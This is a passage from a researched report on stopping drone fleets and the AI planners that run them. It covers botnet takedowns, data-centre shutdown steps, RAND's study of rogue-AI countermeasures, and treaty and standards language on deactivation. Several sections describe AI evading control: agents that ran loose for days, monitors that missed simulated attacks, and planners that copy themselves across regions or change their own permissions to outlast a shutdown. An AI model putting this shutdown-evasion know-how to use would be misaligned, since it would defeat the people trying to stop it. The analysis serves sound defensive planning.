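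Robotaxi companies want a car to stop in uncertain situations, which is usually right for a single car. When hundreds stop together, they can delay ambulances and fire engines, and a passenger in a fast lane may be in more danger in a stopped car than in a moving one. The requirement that a halt end in a safe state must therefore apply to the whole fleet, not only to each vehicle.

### Stops that caused the damage

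Trying to stop a vehicle can destroy it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Late Recovery Attempt Doomed Tethered Aerostat* reports on a US Air Force balloon whose crew began pulling it down late, in strong gusts. An earlier retrieval would probably have been routine. During the hurried retrieval, turbulence and cable tension tipped the balloon's nose down by 60 degrees, and it dived into private land about 100 yards from its base. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost $8.8 million.

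A stop function can also go off by accident. The personal blog Christian Fighter Pilot quotes an account of a Pentagon test report in which a wire from an operator's headset pressed the space bar and triggered a drone's self-destruct. Requiring the operator to press two separate keys makes such accidents much less likely, but it also makes it slower to stop a drone that is heading for a crowd.

A drone ordered to land may fail before it reaches the ground. In June 2026 a British police drone weighing more than 7 kilograms was about 116 metres above houses in Nottinghamshire when its controller warned the pilot to land. One of its folding motor arms had not been locked. Nine seconds after the warning, the drone reported a propulsion fault, began to spin and fell onto a residential street, according to UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026). At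 2 metres per second, a controlled descent from that height would have taken 58 seconds. No one was hurt, but the only reliable way to stop the drone was before take-off, and the operator's checklist did not include checking the lock before every flight.

### How often stops succeed

These investigations found failures that a reliability calculation would probably miss, in systems whose parts were mostly working. An engineer can estimate how often a relay or a radio breaks, but would be unlikely to account for an empty battery holder, a hover order sent to no drones, or a geofence that moved with the show it was supposed to contain.

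These reports are almost useless for estimating how often stops succeed, because a drone that lands when ordered rarely leads to an investigation. Suppose 1% of stops fail, and 90% of failures but only 0.1% of successes are publicly reported. About 90% of the reported stops will then be failures. If 10% of stops fail, at the same reporting rates, the share rises to about 99%. With only a handful of published cases, nobody could tell which failure rate was the real one.

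The Docklands pilot had flown 32 training or public shows and the Orlando pilot about 300, but neither figure shows how many times either pilot had ordered a fleet to stop. Some investigations also stay largely secret. Partly because SpaceX objected, the FAA blacked out most of the reports on Starship's seventh, eighth and ninth flights before giving them to ProPublica. It also withheld the company's estimates of where the debris fell.

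The Docklands report includes one case where scaling back a flight worked. The evening before the show, the same pilot found the wind above the limit and cut a planned ten-drone test to a short hover at 10 metres, and the drones landed normally. The public knows about this only because the fleet fell into the harbour the next night.

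## Shutting down the computers behind a fleet

The pilots in Melbourne and Orlando could still send orders to most of their drones. An owner who cannot do that may try to shut down the computers that plan for the fleet. This brings the drones down only if they need those computers to keep flying or are programmed to land when they lose the link. The computers also have to stay off, which data centre engineers design their systems to prevent.

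A powerful AI system cannot be switched off at a single point because it runs on many machines, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026).

### Revoking access, stopping a job and cutting power

The owner can revoke a planner's access by canceling the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach the drones and other systems. The planner keeps running, but they reject its requests. The effect can be delayed because cloud services often issue temporary keys that stay valid for about an hour, twice as long as a quadcopter's flight.

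Stopping the planning program leaves the machine on. Cloud software often treats a stopped program as a fault and restarts it, unless someone has also cancelled the instruction to keep it running. Cutting power to the building stops every program there, including other customers' work and perhaps the program that would send the drones a stop order. None of these measures erases stored copies of the planner.

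MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that combines the first two methods. An operator can halt a single request, session or AI agent, or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the keys the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

In 2024 CNAS proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation, so a data centre would in effect need renewed permission to keep using them. Versions of this technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to AI chips would also have to agree to include the mechanism in all of them.

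The order of the steps matters if the planner can start new copies of itself. Suppose it runs in three regions, technicians need ten minutes to shut down each one, and a replacement copy takes three minutes to start. If they shut down the regions one after another, new copies will be running before they finish. They first have to block the planner's account from starting new machines, then revoke the account's keys and stop the jobs in all three regions at the same time. They can cut the power wherever a job is still running. The planner must not be able to change its own account's permissions, or it could remove the block on new machines.

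### What keeps a data centre running

Cutting a data centre's grid supply usually doesn't shut down its computers immediately. Batteries power them until diesel generators start, and the generators run for as long as they have fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store more. Centres built only for training AI sometimes have less backup, because an interrupted training run can restart from its last saved state.

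The figures below are rough engineering values, and individual centres differ widely.

| Protection | Typical figure | Effect on a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 5 to 15 minutes | The computers stay on while the generators start |
| Diesel generators | Start in 10 to 15 seconds, with fuel for 12 to 48 hours | The centre outlasts a quadcopter's flight many times over |
| A running copy in another region | Takes over in a few seconds to three minutes | The drones lose the planner only briefly |
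| Automatic restart on another machine | Just under six minutes with the usual settings of Kubernetes, a common program for managing servers | The planner returns during the flight |
| A stored copy | Minutes to hours, depending on its size and whether a suitable computer is free | Someone can restart the planner later |

Suppose the owner of the 100 quadcopters in the earlier example cuts the grid supply at minute 5, when the drones have 25 minutes of battery left. Generators with 12 hours of fuel could keep the planner running almost 29 times as long as the drones can stay in the air. To stop the computers at once, someone has to disconnect the backup batteries and generators as well. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that does this, but each button covers only one room.

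A copy in another region can take over after someone presses that button. Monitoring software might check the first centre every 30 seconds and switch after three failed checks, which takes up to 90 seconds. If other computers keep using the old address for another minute, the whole change takes up to two and a half minutes. The drones would then have more than 22 minutes of flight left.

Such copies make an accidental loss of the whole planner extremely unlikely. If each of three regions is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, all three are down together a billionth of the time, or about a thirtieth of a second per year. But the regions usually share an account, a set of keys and a system for distributing updates. A fault in one of these shared parts can disable every copy, and the owner can also use them to stop all the copies at once.

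Failover time also affects whether drones that need renewed permission to fly will land. If their permission lasts 60 seconds, they start to land before the second region takes over, but if it lasts five minutes and the second region has a copy of the permission key, they keep flying. The owner therefore needs to know every place that holds the key.

Some copies of a model may be outside the owner's control. Anyone can download the open model Kimi K2, for example, so nobody can recall every copy. Its 500-gigabyte version fits on a portable drive and takes about seven minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Closing a data centre may cut the fleet off from a large language model, but a laptop can still divide the tasks among the drones if someone has prepared a spare planning program.

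### GameOver Zeus, a network without a central server

Police have shut down botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, while the criminals tried to keep them running. Criminals used one such botnet, GameOver Zeus, to steal millions of dollars from businesses, according to the US Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

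Earlier versions of Zeus took orders from central servers, which security firms could trace and block. In GameOver Zeus, the infected computers passed updates and stolen data to one another, which left no single point of failure (MajorGeeks, *'Operation Tovar' disrupts GameOver Zeus botnet and Cryptolocker*). The criminals still had their own equipment behind this network, in half a dozen countries (Justice Department (2014)).

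The authorities attacked the way the infected computers found one another. Each computer kept a list of others to contact. Investigators and security firms put the addresses of their own machines into these lists until the infected computers no longer reached the criminals. A computer that lost its contacts would look for orders at new web addresses that a formula produced each week, so the authorities also had to control addresses that nobody had registered yet.

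Preparing the takeover of the Gameover botnet took months. CrowdStrike, a security firm that took part, describes the technical analysis, investigation and legal drafting that led to a temporary restraining order in *GameOver* (2014). Lemos (2014), in *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, reports that agencies from a dozen nations and nearly 20 companies and academic organisations took part. The Shadowserver Foundation, which supplied infrastructure for the operation, dates the takeover to 30 May 2014.

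The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to a substitute server that a US court had authorised. According to the FBI's Robert Anderson, the court also allowed the agency to give victims' internet addresses to emergency response teams and internet providers, who could help remove the infection.

By July, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The number of infected computers had fallen by only 31% in about six weeks. If it had kept falling by the same percentage every six weeks, cleaning 99% of them would have taken about 17 months. That July, researchers also found a new version of the malware that didn't use the peer-to-peer network.

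The operation ended the criminals' control of the network, but most of the machines were still running the malware. An infected office computer can safely go months before someone cleans it. Drones in the same situation would still be flying, and their owner would have to find them somewhere to land before the batteries ran out.

### Emotet's removal and return

Emotet began as malware that stole banking details and became a delivery service for other criminals' malware. Unlike GameOver Zeus, it depended on control servers, but it had several hundred of them around the world. German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018. On 27 January 2021, Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that authorities in eight countries had taken over the servers together. If the authorities had seized the servers one country at a time, the criminals could have moved control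 to the remaining ones.

The police then put their own file on the botnet's update servers, and the infected computers downloaded it like any other update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals and, on 25 April 2021, removed Emotet from them. This was close to an ideal stop order. It reached computers whose owners did not know they were infected, and the computers accepted it because it came from the servers that normally sent the malware its updates.

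Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, less than ten months after the takeover. Its operators rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, another botnet, which installed Emotet on computers it had already infected. The police had removed Emotet from the infected computers, but people who could rebuild the network were still free and had another way to reach victims. The takeover therefore met most of the six conditions for a halt but not the last, which is that the network cannot restart.

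| | GameOver Zeus | Emotet |
|---|---|---|
| How orders spread | Between infected computers | From several hundred servers |
| Preparation | Months | More than two years |
| Legal basis | US court orders, with support from foreign police | Seizures and searches under several countries' laws |
| Countries | About 12 | 8 |
| What the authorities took over | The lists of contacts and the fallback addresses | The servers and their update system |
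| What came back | A new version within weeks | The botnet itself after less than ten months |

Both cases show that a network spread over many machines can have a shared mechanism that outsiders can take over. In a swarm, this might be the method drones use to recognise new members, or the system that sends them software updates. If the swarm accepted only signed messages, an outsider would need the key or a flaw in the software to take over such a mechanism. An owner already has the keys and does not need a court's permission to stop their own drones.

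Shutting down a botnet differs from stopping a drone fleet mainly in the time available and the ease of locating the machines. The police could prepare for months because the botnets kept running while investigators studied them. They could also identify infected computers by their internet addresses and ask the providers to contact the owners. A drone in a radio mesh may have no internet address, and it moves. Taking over its network doesn't bring it down, and a failed attempt could make it crash on someone. The botnet operations are therefore a better model for preparing in the months before launch, when an owner can find every copy of the planner and rehearse a shutdown, than for stopping a fleet during a half-hour flight.

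### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's staff owned the computers they needed to stop and had full access to them, but they still took about 45 minutes. Knight was an American brokerage firm whose trades made up roughly a tenth of US share trading. Its failure on 1 August 2012 is the subject of an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the trouble developed:

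1. Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed trades, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
2. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out orders and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
3. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server started the old function.
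4. Without the count of completed trades, the server didn't stop when an order was complete. It kept sending new ones.

While handling 212 customer orders, the system made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and left Knight with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that went to faulty software rose from one-eighth to 100%.

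A fleet owner could make the same error. If one drone in eight behaves strangely after an update, the owner may blame the update and reverse it on every drone. But if the strange drones are the ones that missed the update, reversing it spreads the fault to the rest. Stopping the fleet first gives the owner time to find the cause, provided the drones can stop safely where they are.

Knight had warnings and limits, but none of them stopped the trading. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than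 a second.

Another Knight trading group already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build one. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC (2013)).

Disconnecting a trading system is simpler than stopping a swarm, because drones in the air can fall on people. But the Knight case also shows why a system should stop automatically at a set limit, before people diagnose the fault. A fleet could, for example, stop following the planner and start landing once too many drones leave their assigned area or report errors. In Melbourne, a limit on errors might have brought most of the fleet down over the launch site.

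### From the first alert to the decision

Noticing a problem can take much longer than it did at Knight. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's agents were active on the internet for four days in July 2026 without anyone stopping them. In its own incident report, however, OpenAI says it moved to contain them on 20 July, nine days after their attack began.

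OpenAI now uses an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reports. This rule is useful because the agent stops if staff remain uncertain, but the quadcopters in the earlier example can complete a flight in 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. That would suit a drone fleet better, but it would also stop some healthy fleets by mistake.

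Before anyone shuts down the computers, a person or program also has to detect the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so these results don't show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary faults. They do suggest that a fleet's last protection should not depend on detecting that the planner has gone wrong. Drones with a permission that expires don't depend on detection, although a person still has to decide whether to renew the permission.

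### RAND's three last resorts

All these measures depend on knowing which computers to stop. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written much about keeping AI under control and very little about what to do once it has escaped. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He considers three responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, though he thinks they would probably be part of any overall strategy.

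The most destructive of the three is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space would produce a brief pulse that creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across an antenna 1 centimetre long, which could destroy small components connected to it. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the field tenfold. Large data centres, the main targets, may have similar protection and so might survive.

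The number of explosions is another obstacle. One warhead could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive over three-quarters of the peak strength. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

and they could not all happen together, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100.

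Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold. The pulse would have to do enough damage, the United States would need enough suitable warheads, the attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back, and other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly if the attack had to be global. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover while people were still without electricity.

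His study does not discuss drone fleets, but a quadcopter flying outdoors has no building to protect it, so the pulse might destroy many drones while the data centre that coordinates them keeps working. It would also cause far more destruction than is justified to stop a fleet that will run out of battery within half an hour.

The second response is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer examines three ways to try it.

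- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which routes lead where, using a system called BGP. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems would probably try to reverse the change.
- **Names.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
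- **Cables and exchanges.** Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite and private connections.

Vermeer considers the root servers the most practical target of the three, but each method would only contain the AI, leaving its copies running. People would then have to find those copies without using the internet. Shutting down the internet would also damage the financial system, public safety and other services that depend on it.

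An internet shutdown might hardly affect a drone fleet. It could cut the fleet off from a distant planner, but the fleet's own radio mesh and a ground station near the launch site do not need the internet. If the owner's stop order normally travelled over the internet, the shutdown would block that too.

The third response is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. He also describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might be able to use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a hunter capable enough to defeat the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could not control it.

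Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. A kill switch for the vermin would itself be a risk, because the rogue AI might find and use it. For a drone fleet, such a program would also need a way into the drones, and the authentication that protects a swarm from false stop orders would help keep it out.

If officials used all three, he suggests, specialised AI could remove the rogue AI, an internet shutdown could then limit its spread, and the electromagnetic pulse would be the last resort. He doubts that even this would be enough. He mainly recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on coordinated local and national responses beforehand. Officials might then be able to switch off data centres in an orderly way, with the operators' cooperation.

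### Who did it, and how quickly officials could tell

RAND also ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to find out what officials would need in a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

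The scenario began with a cyberattack on drones, robots, driverless vehicles and systems such as water and power supplies. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents acting outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for military action around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess could make the crisis worse.

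The participants mentioned some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting vital infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous drones and robots. Similarly, a fleet owner can sensibly stop launches and switch off the chargers before finding out whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or the AI itself.

The participants were much less confident that anyone could carry out a wider shutdown. They rated the US government's ability to shut down drones, robots and similar systems as poor, and doubted that a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need to know which systems were in use and get help from the companies that built and ran them, some of them abroad. Some participants thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because a software command might not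 work on a compromised machine. In one run, participants pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised the telephone and data networks officials would use to organise the response.

These judgments come from people discussing an invented crisis, and nobody tried to shut down a real system. The scenario also assumed that the AI had already spread widely. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better response plans and perhaps tools for tracing the attack, which could show whether those tools would change the participants' decisions.

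The exercise also did not measure how long such a decision would take. Each run lasted two hours, and after an imaginary week the organisers revealed who was responsible. If officials needed a real week to give the order, a drone that took off every 95 minutes could make about 106 flights in that time.

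## What law, standards and treaties require of a stop function

Long before drones existed, treaties regulated weapons that nobody could call back. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which covers naval mines that explode on contact, forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

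The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of the loss of control, because no mine of the time could receive a stop order. A drone that shuts down unless its permission is renewed works on the same principle. The convention does not apply to aircraft, but its limit can be compared with drone flight times. A quadcopter with a half-hour battery would come down within the hour, though its warhead would also have to become harmless. A Shahed that lost its link at the start of an 11-hour flight would exceed the limit by ten hours.

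A 1996 protocol on landmines sets more exact requirements. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, at most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, for example by running down its battery. With both mechanisms, at most one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

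If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the limits are

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 mines not destroyed after 30 days

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mines still working after 120 days

The backup has to disable at least 99% of the mines that fail to destroy themselves. Disabled mines still contain explosive, and so would an armed drone that landed with an empty battery. For this reason, *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) likens drones that malfunction or are shot down to unexploded cluster munitions.

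Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether, but the protocol remains a good model for a stop rule because it sets a time limit and a maximum failure rate, and requires a second mechanism in case the first fails. Military rules for autonomous weapons are much less precise.

### American rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its version of January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Several of its provisions do concern stopping:

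- Trained operators must have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions".
- A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.
- A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, which attacks only targets an operator has selected, must not choose new ones when its communications fail.
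- The department's principles for AI include the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

A swarm could comply with the second provision without landing, by ending its attack and circling until its batteries ran low. The third provision cannot apply to a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon chooses its own targets. If the weapon loses its link, the main protection is the time and area limits its commander set before launch.

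The directive binds only the US military, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. In cases of urgent military need, a senior official can also waive the special review for autonomous weapons, but not the legal review.

The United States also drew up the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It recommends safeguards against failure and gives "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" as an example. It is not legally binding and sets no time limit or failure rate.

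### The text agreed in Geneva

A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met formally for 30 days over three years to discuss possible international rules for lethal autonomous weapons, and adopted a non-binding report in September 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gave the adoption date as 4 September, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* dates the agreement to 5 September, probably because the chair proposed stopping the clock on the last day and the talks continued past midnight.

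It describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The weapon can be "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, argues that the new wording could cover much looser networks. In such a network, one sensor may find a target, a second machine confirm it and a third attack. These roles can change during the operation, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which machines make up the weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

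For a swarm, a duty to deactivate "the weapon" could apply to each drone, or to the whole fleet together with its planner in a data centre. An army that took the narrow reading could test the kill switch on one drone and consider the duty fulfilled. Under the wide reading, it would also have to show that the rest of the fleet did not take over the stopped drone's task.

In den Bosch also stated for the record that whether a machine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended (United Nations). He distinguished between a particular group of targets that soldiers have chosen, such as one enemy formation, and a category from which the machine chooses its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The drone at Zaporizhzhia would probably count if it picked its own target, as Ukrainian experts believe it did.

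*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the experts' draft from the previous winter, would have required a way to deactivate such weapons in good time "and/or" a mechanism for them to destroy, disable or neutralise themselves. The "and/or" would have let a state choose between a stop order and an automatic mechanism. A drone without an antenna could comply by carrying a timer that disables it. If designers counted an empty battery as self-deactivation, as the landmine protocol does, almost any electric drone might comply.

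In the last week of talks, the draft still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) later reported that, after changes by Russia, the United States and other states, the final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It does not list deactivation among the cuts, which suggests that deactivation survived in some form.

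Losing the word "reliability" still weakens any stop requirement, because diplomats could have used it as the basis for a failure rate like the landmine protocol's one in 1,000. The cut to the language on design and development is as important, because an owner has to build in a stop path before the first flight.

### What the review conference decided

The CCW's members held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before it opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) said that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted members to have one year to negotiate a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

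The conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one. If the experts use the full two years, a binding rule on stopping these weapons is unlikely before late 2028, and it would apply only to states that joined it.

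### The case for and against a binding treaty

Most governments want negotiations. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's members to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations". According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September 2026, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

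Austria argued at a preparatory meeting that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. It also thought more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing (United Nations). The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law fully covers these weapons. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, claimed that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide how humans control them. The United States also prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility on human judgment (Reuters). Türkiye accepted the September text on the understanding that it created no new obligations. It did not want the text to become the basis of a treaty or to require constant human control at every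 stage of a weapon's use (United Nations).

The two sides disagree less about stopping a weapon than their speeches suggest. The American directive already requires a way to deactivate a weapon, and Russia says human control is important for complying with the law. The dispute is mainly about whether other countries could hold the United States and Russia to these positions. A neighbouring country or a court could cite a binding rule after an accident, whereas a new government can change national guidelines.

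Opponents of a treaty can also argue that a stop function would be hard to verify, a problem diplomats barely mention in their statements. An inspector can count missiles, but a stop function is largely software, and its owner can remove it with an update after the inspection. Türkiye ruled out any duty to share source code, and without one, checking would be even harder. A timer with its own hardware, such as a separate board that cuts the motors, would be easier to inspect than code in the swarm's program.

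A treaty could also be poorly suited to swarms. Verbruggen argues that most arms control treaties limit individual weapons, while the danger of a swarm comes from how its members act together. This objection still holds, although her article's claim that no true swarms existed is out of date. Even if each drone stayed within its own limits, the fleet could keep attacking by sending replacements.

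Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a further gap in the September report. Once jamming cuts a drone's link, responsibility can depend only on what people did before launch. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander whose drone unexpectedly killed civilians while out of contact would probably escape prosecution. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

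A time limit set before launch would help with part of this problem because it still works after the link fails. It would reduce how long a faulty drone could fly, and investigators could look for flight past the limit as a clear breach. But it would not prevent a wrong choice within the permitted time. Verbruggen describes an American test in December 2020 in which two weapons followed a playbook of approved behaviours and still bombed the wrong target.

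### Rules for civil drones

The American rules for small drones, Part 107, are written for one pilot flying one aircraft within sight. The pilot must make sure the drone poses no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Light shows need a waiver because Part 107 otherwise forbids one person to fly several drones at once.

In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed general rules, called Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The draft would make the company, rather than the individual pilot, responsible for flights. An operations supervisor would answer for the whole operation, while flight coordinators would watch highly automated drones and intervene when necessary. For package deliveries, a company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones active at once. Stopping such a fleet would therefore depend more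 on the company's staff and software than on a pilot's hand controller.

European rules are more specific about the stop path. Drones in classes C5 and C6 must give the pilot a way to end the flight independently of the automatic flight controls. This mechanism must force the drone down and prevent it from flying sideways under power. PX4's built-in termination function would not be enough by itself because it runs on the autopilot it is supposed to stop. A separate relay could meet the independence requirement, provided the rotors also lost power quickly.

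For riskier flights, Europe uses a method called SORA to set safety requirements. One of these is containment, which means keeping a drone inside its planned area. The version that the EU's aviation safety agency adopted in 2019 sets two main conditions for enhanced containment. The drone must leave its operational area less often than once in 10,000 flight hours, and no single failure may take it beyond the safety buffer around that area.

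These limits apply to each drone. If 100 drones fly for half an hour, they accumulate 50 flight hours. At the permitted rate, the chance that at least one leaves the area is about

50 / 10,000 = 0.5%

or one fleet flight in 200. A company that flew its fleet every day would then expect a drone to escape every six or seven months, even though each drone was at the legal limit. The condition on single failures does not help much if a bad update causes the same failure in all 100.

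### The AI Act and the emergency stop

Once its duties for high-risk AI take effect, the EU's AI Act will explicitly require that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". That wording suits a drone fleet well, because cutting the motors over a crowd would not be safe.

But the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves much of civil aviation, including drones, to separate legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new drone rules under that legislation, so the stop requirement may reach drones only indirectly. A company could not assume that a stop button in its planning software would also satisfy the aviation rules.

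The closest thing to a fleet-wide stop requirement is in the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. When machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. An emergency stop on one part of a production line may therefore have to halt the conveyor that feeds it. The directive excludes means of transport by air, so it is more a model for regulators than a rule drone fleets must meet.

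Two industrial standards would also suit a drone swarm. IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting the power immediately, stopping under control before cutting the power, and stopping with the power left on. For a quadcopter, these correspond roughly to cutting the motors, landing and hovering. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop override every other function and that resetting it not restart the machine. An owner who applied this to a swarm would have to rank the stop order above the mission and require a separate command before any drone took off again.

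### How to prove that a stop works

American test ranges require flight termination systems to have a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. The Range Commanders Council publishes this standard as RCC 319. The confidence level matters because a system can pass a short test by luck.

Suppose a system really works 99.9% of the time. The chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is 0.999^*n*. To rule out a less reliable system with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

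0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

So the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,740.

Engineers test a termination system's parts under heat, cold, vibration and low voltage, use redundant circuits, and calculate the reliability of the whole system. This is cheaper than destroying 2,995 rockets to test it, but the calculation would not have revealed that the Army balloon's batteries were missing.

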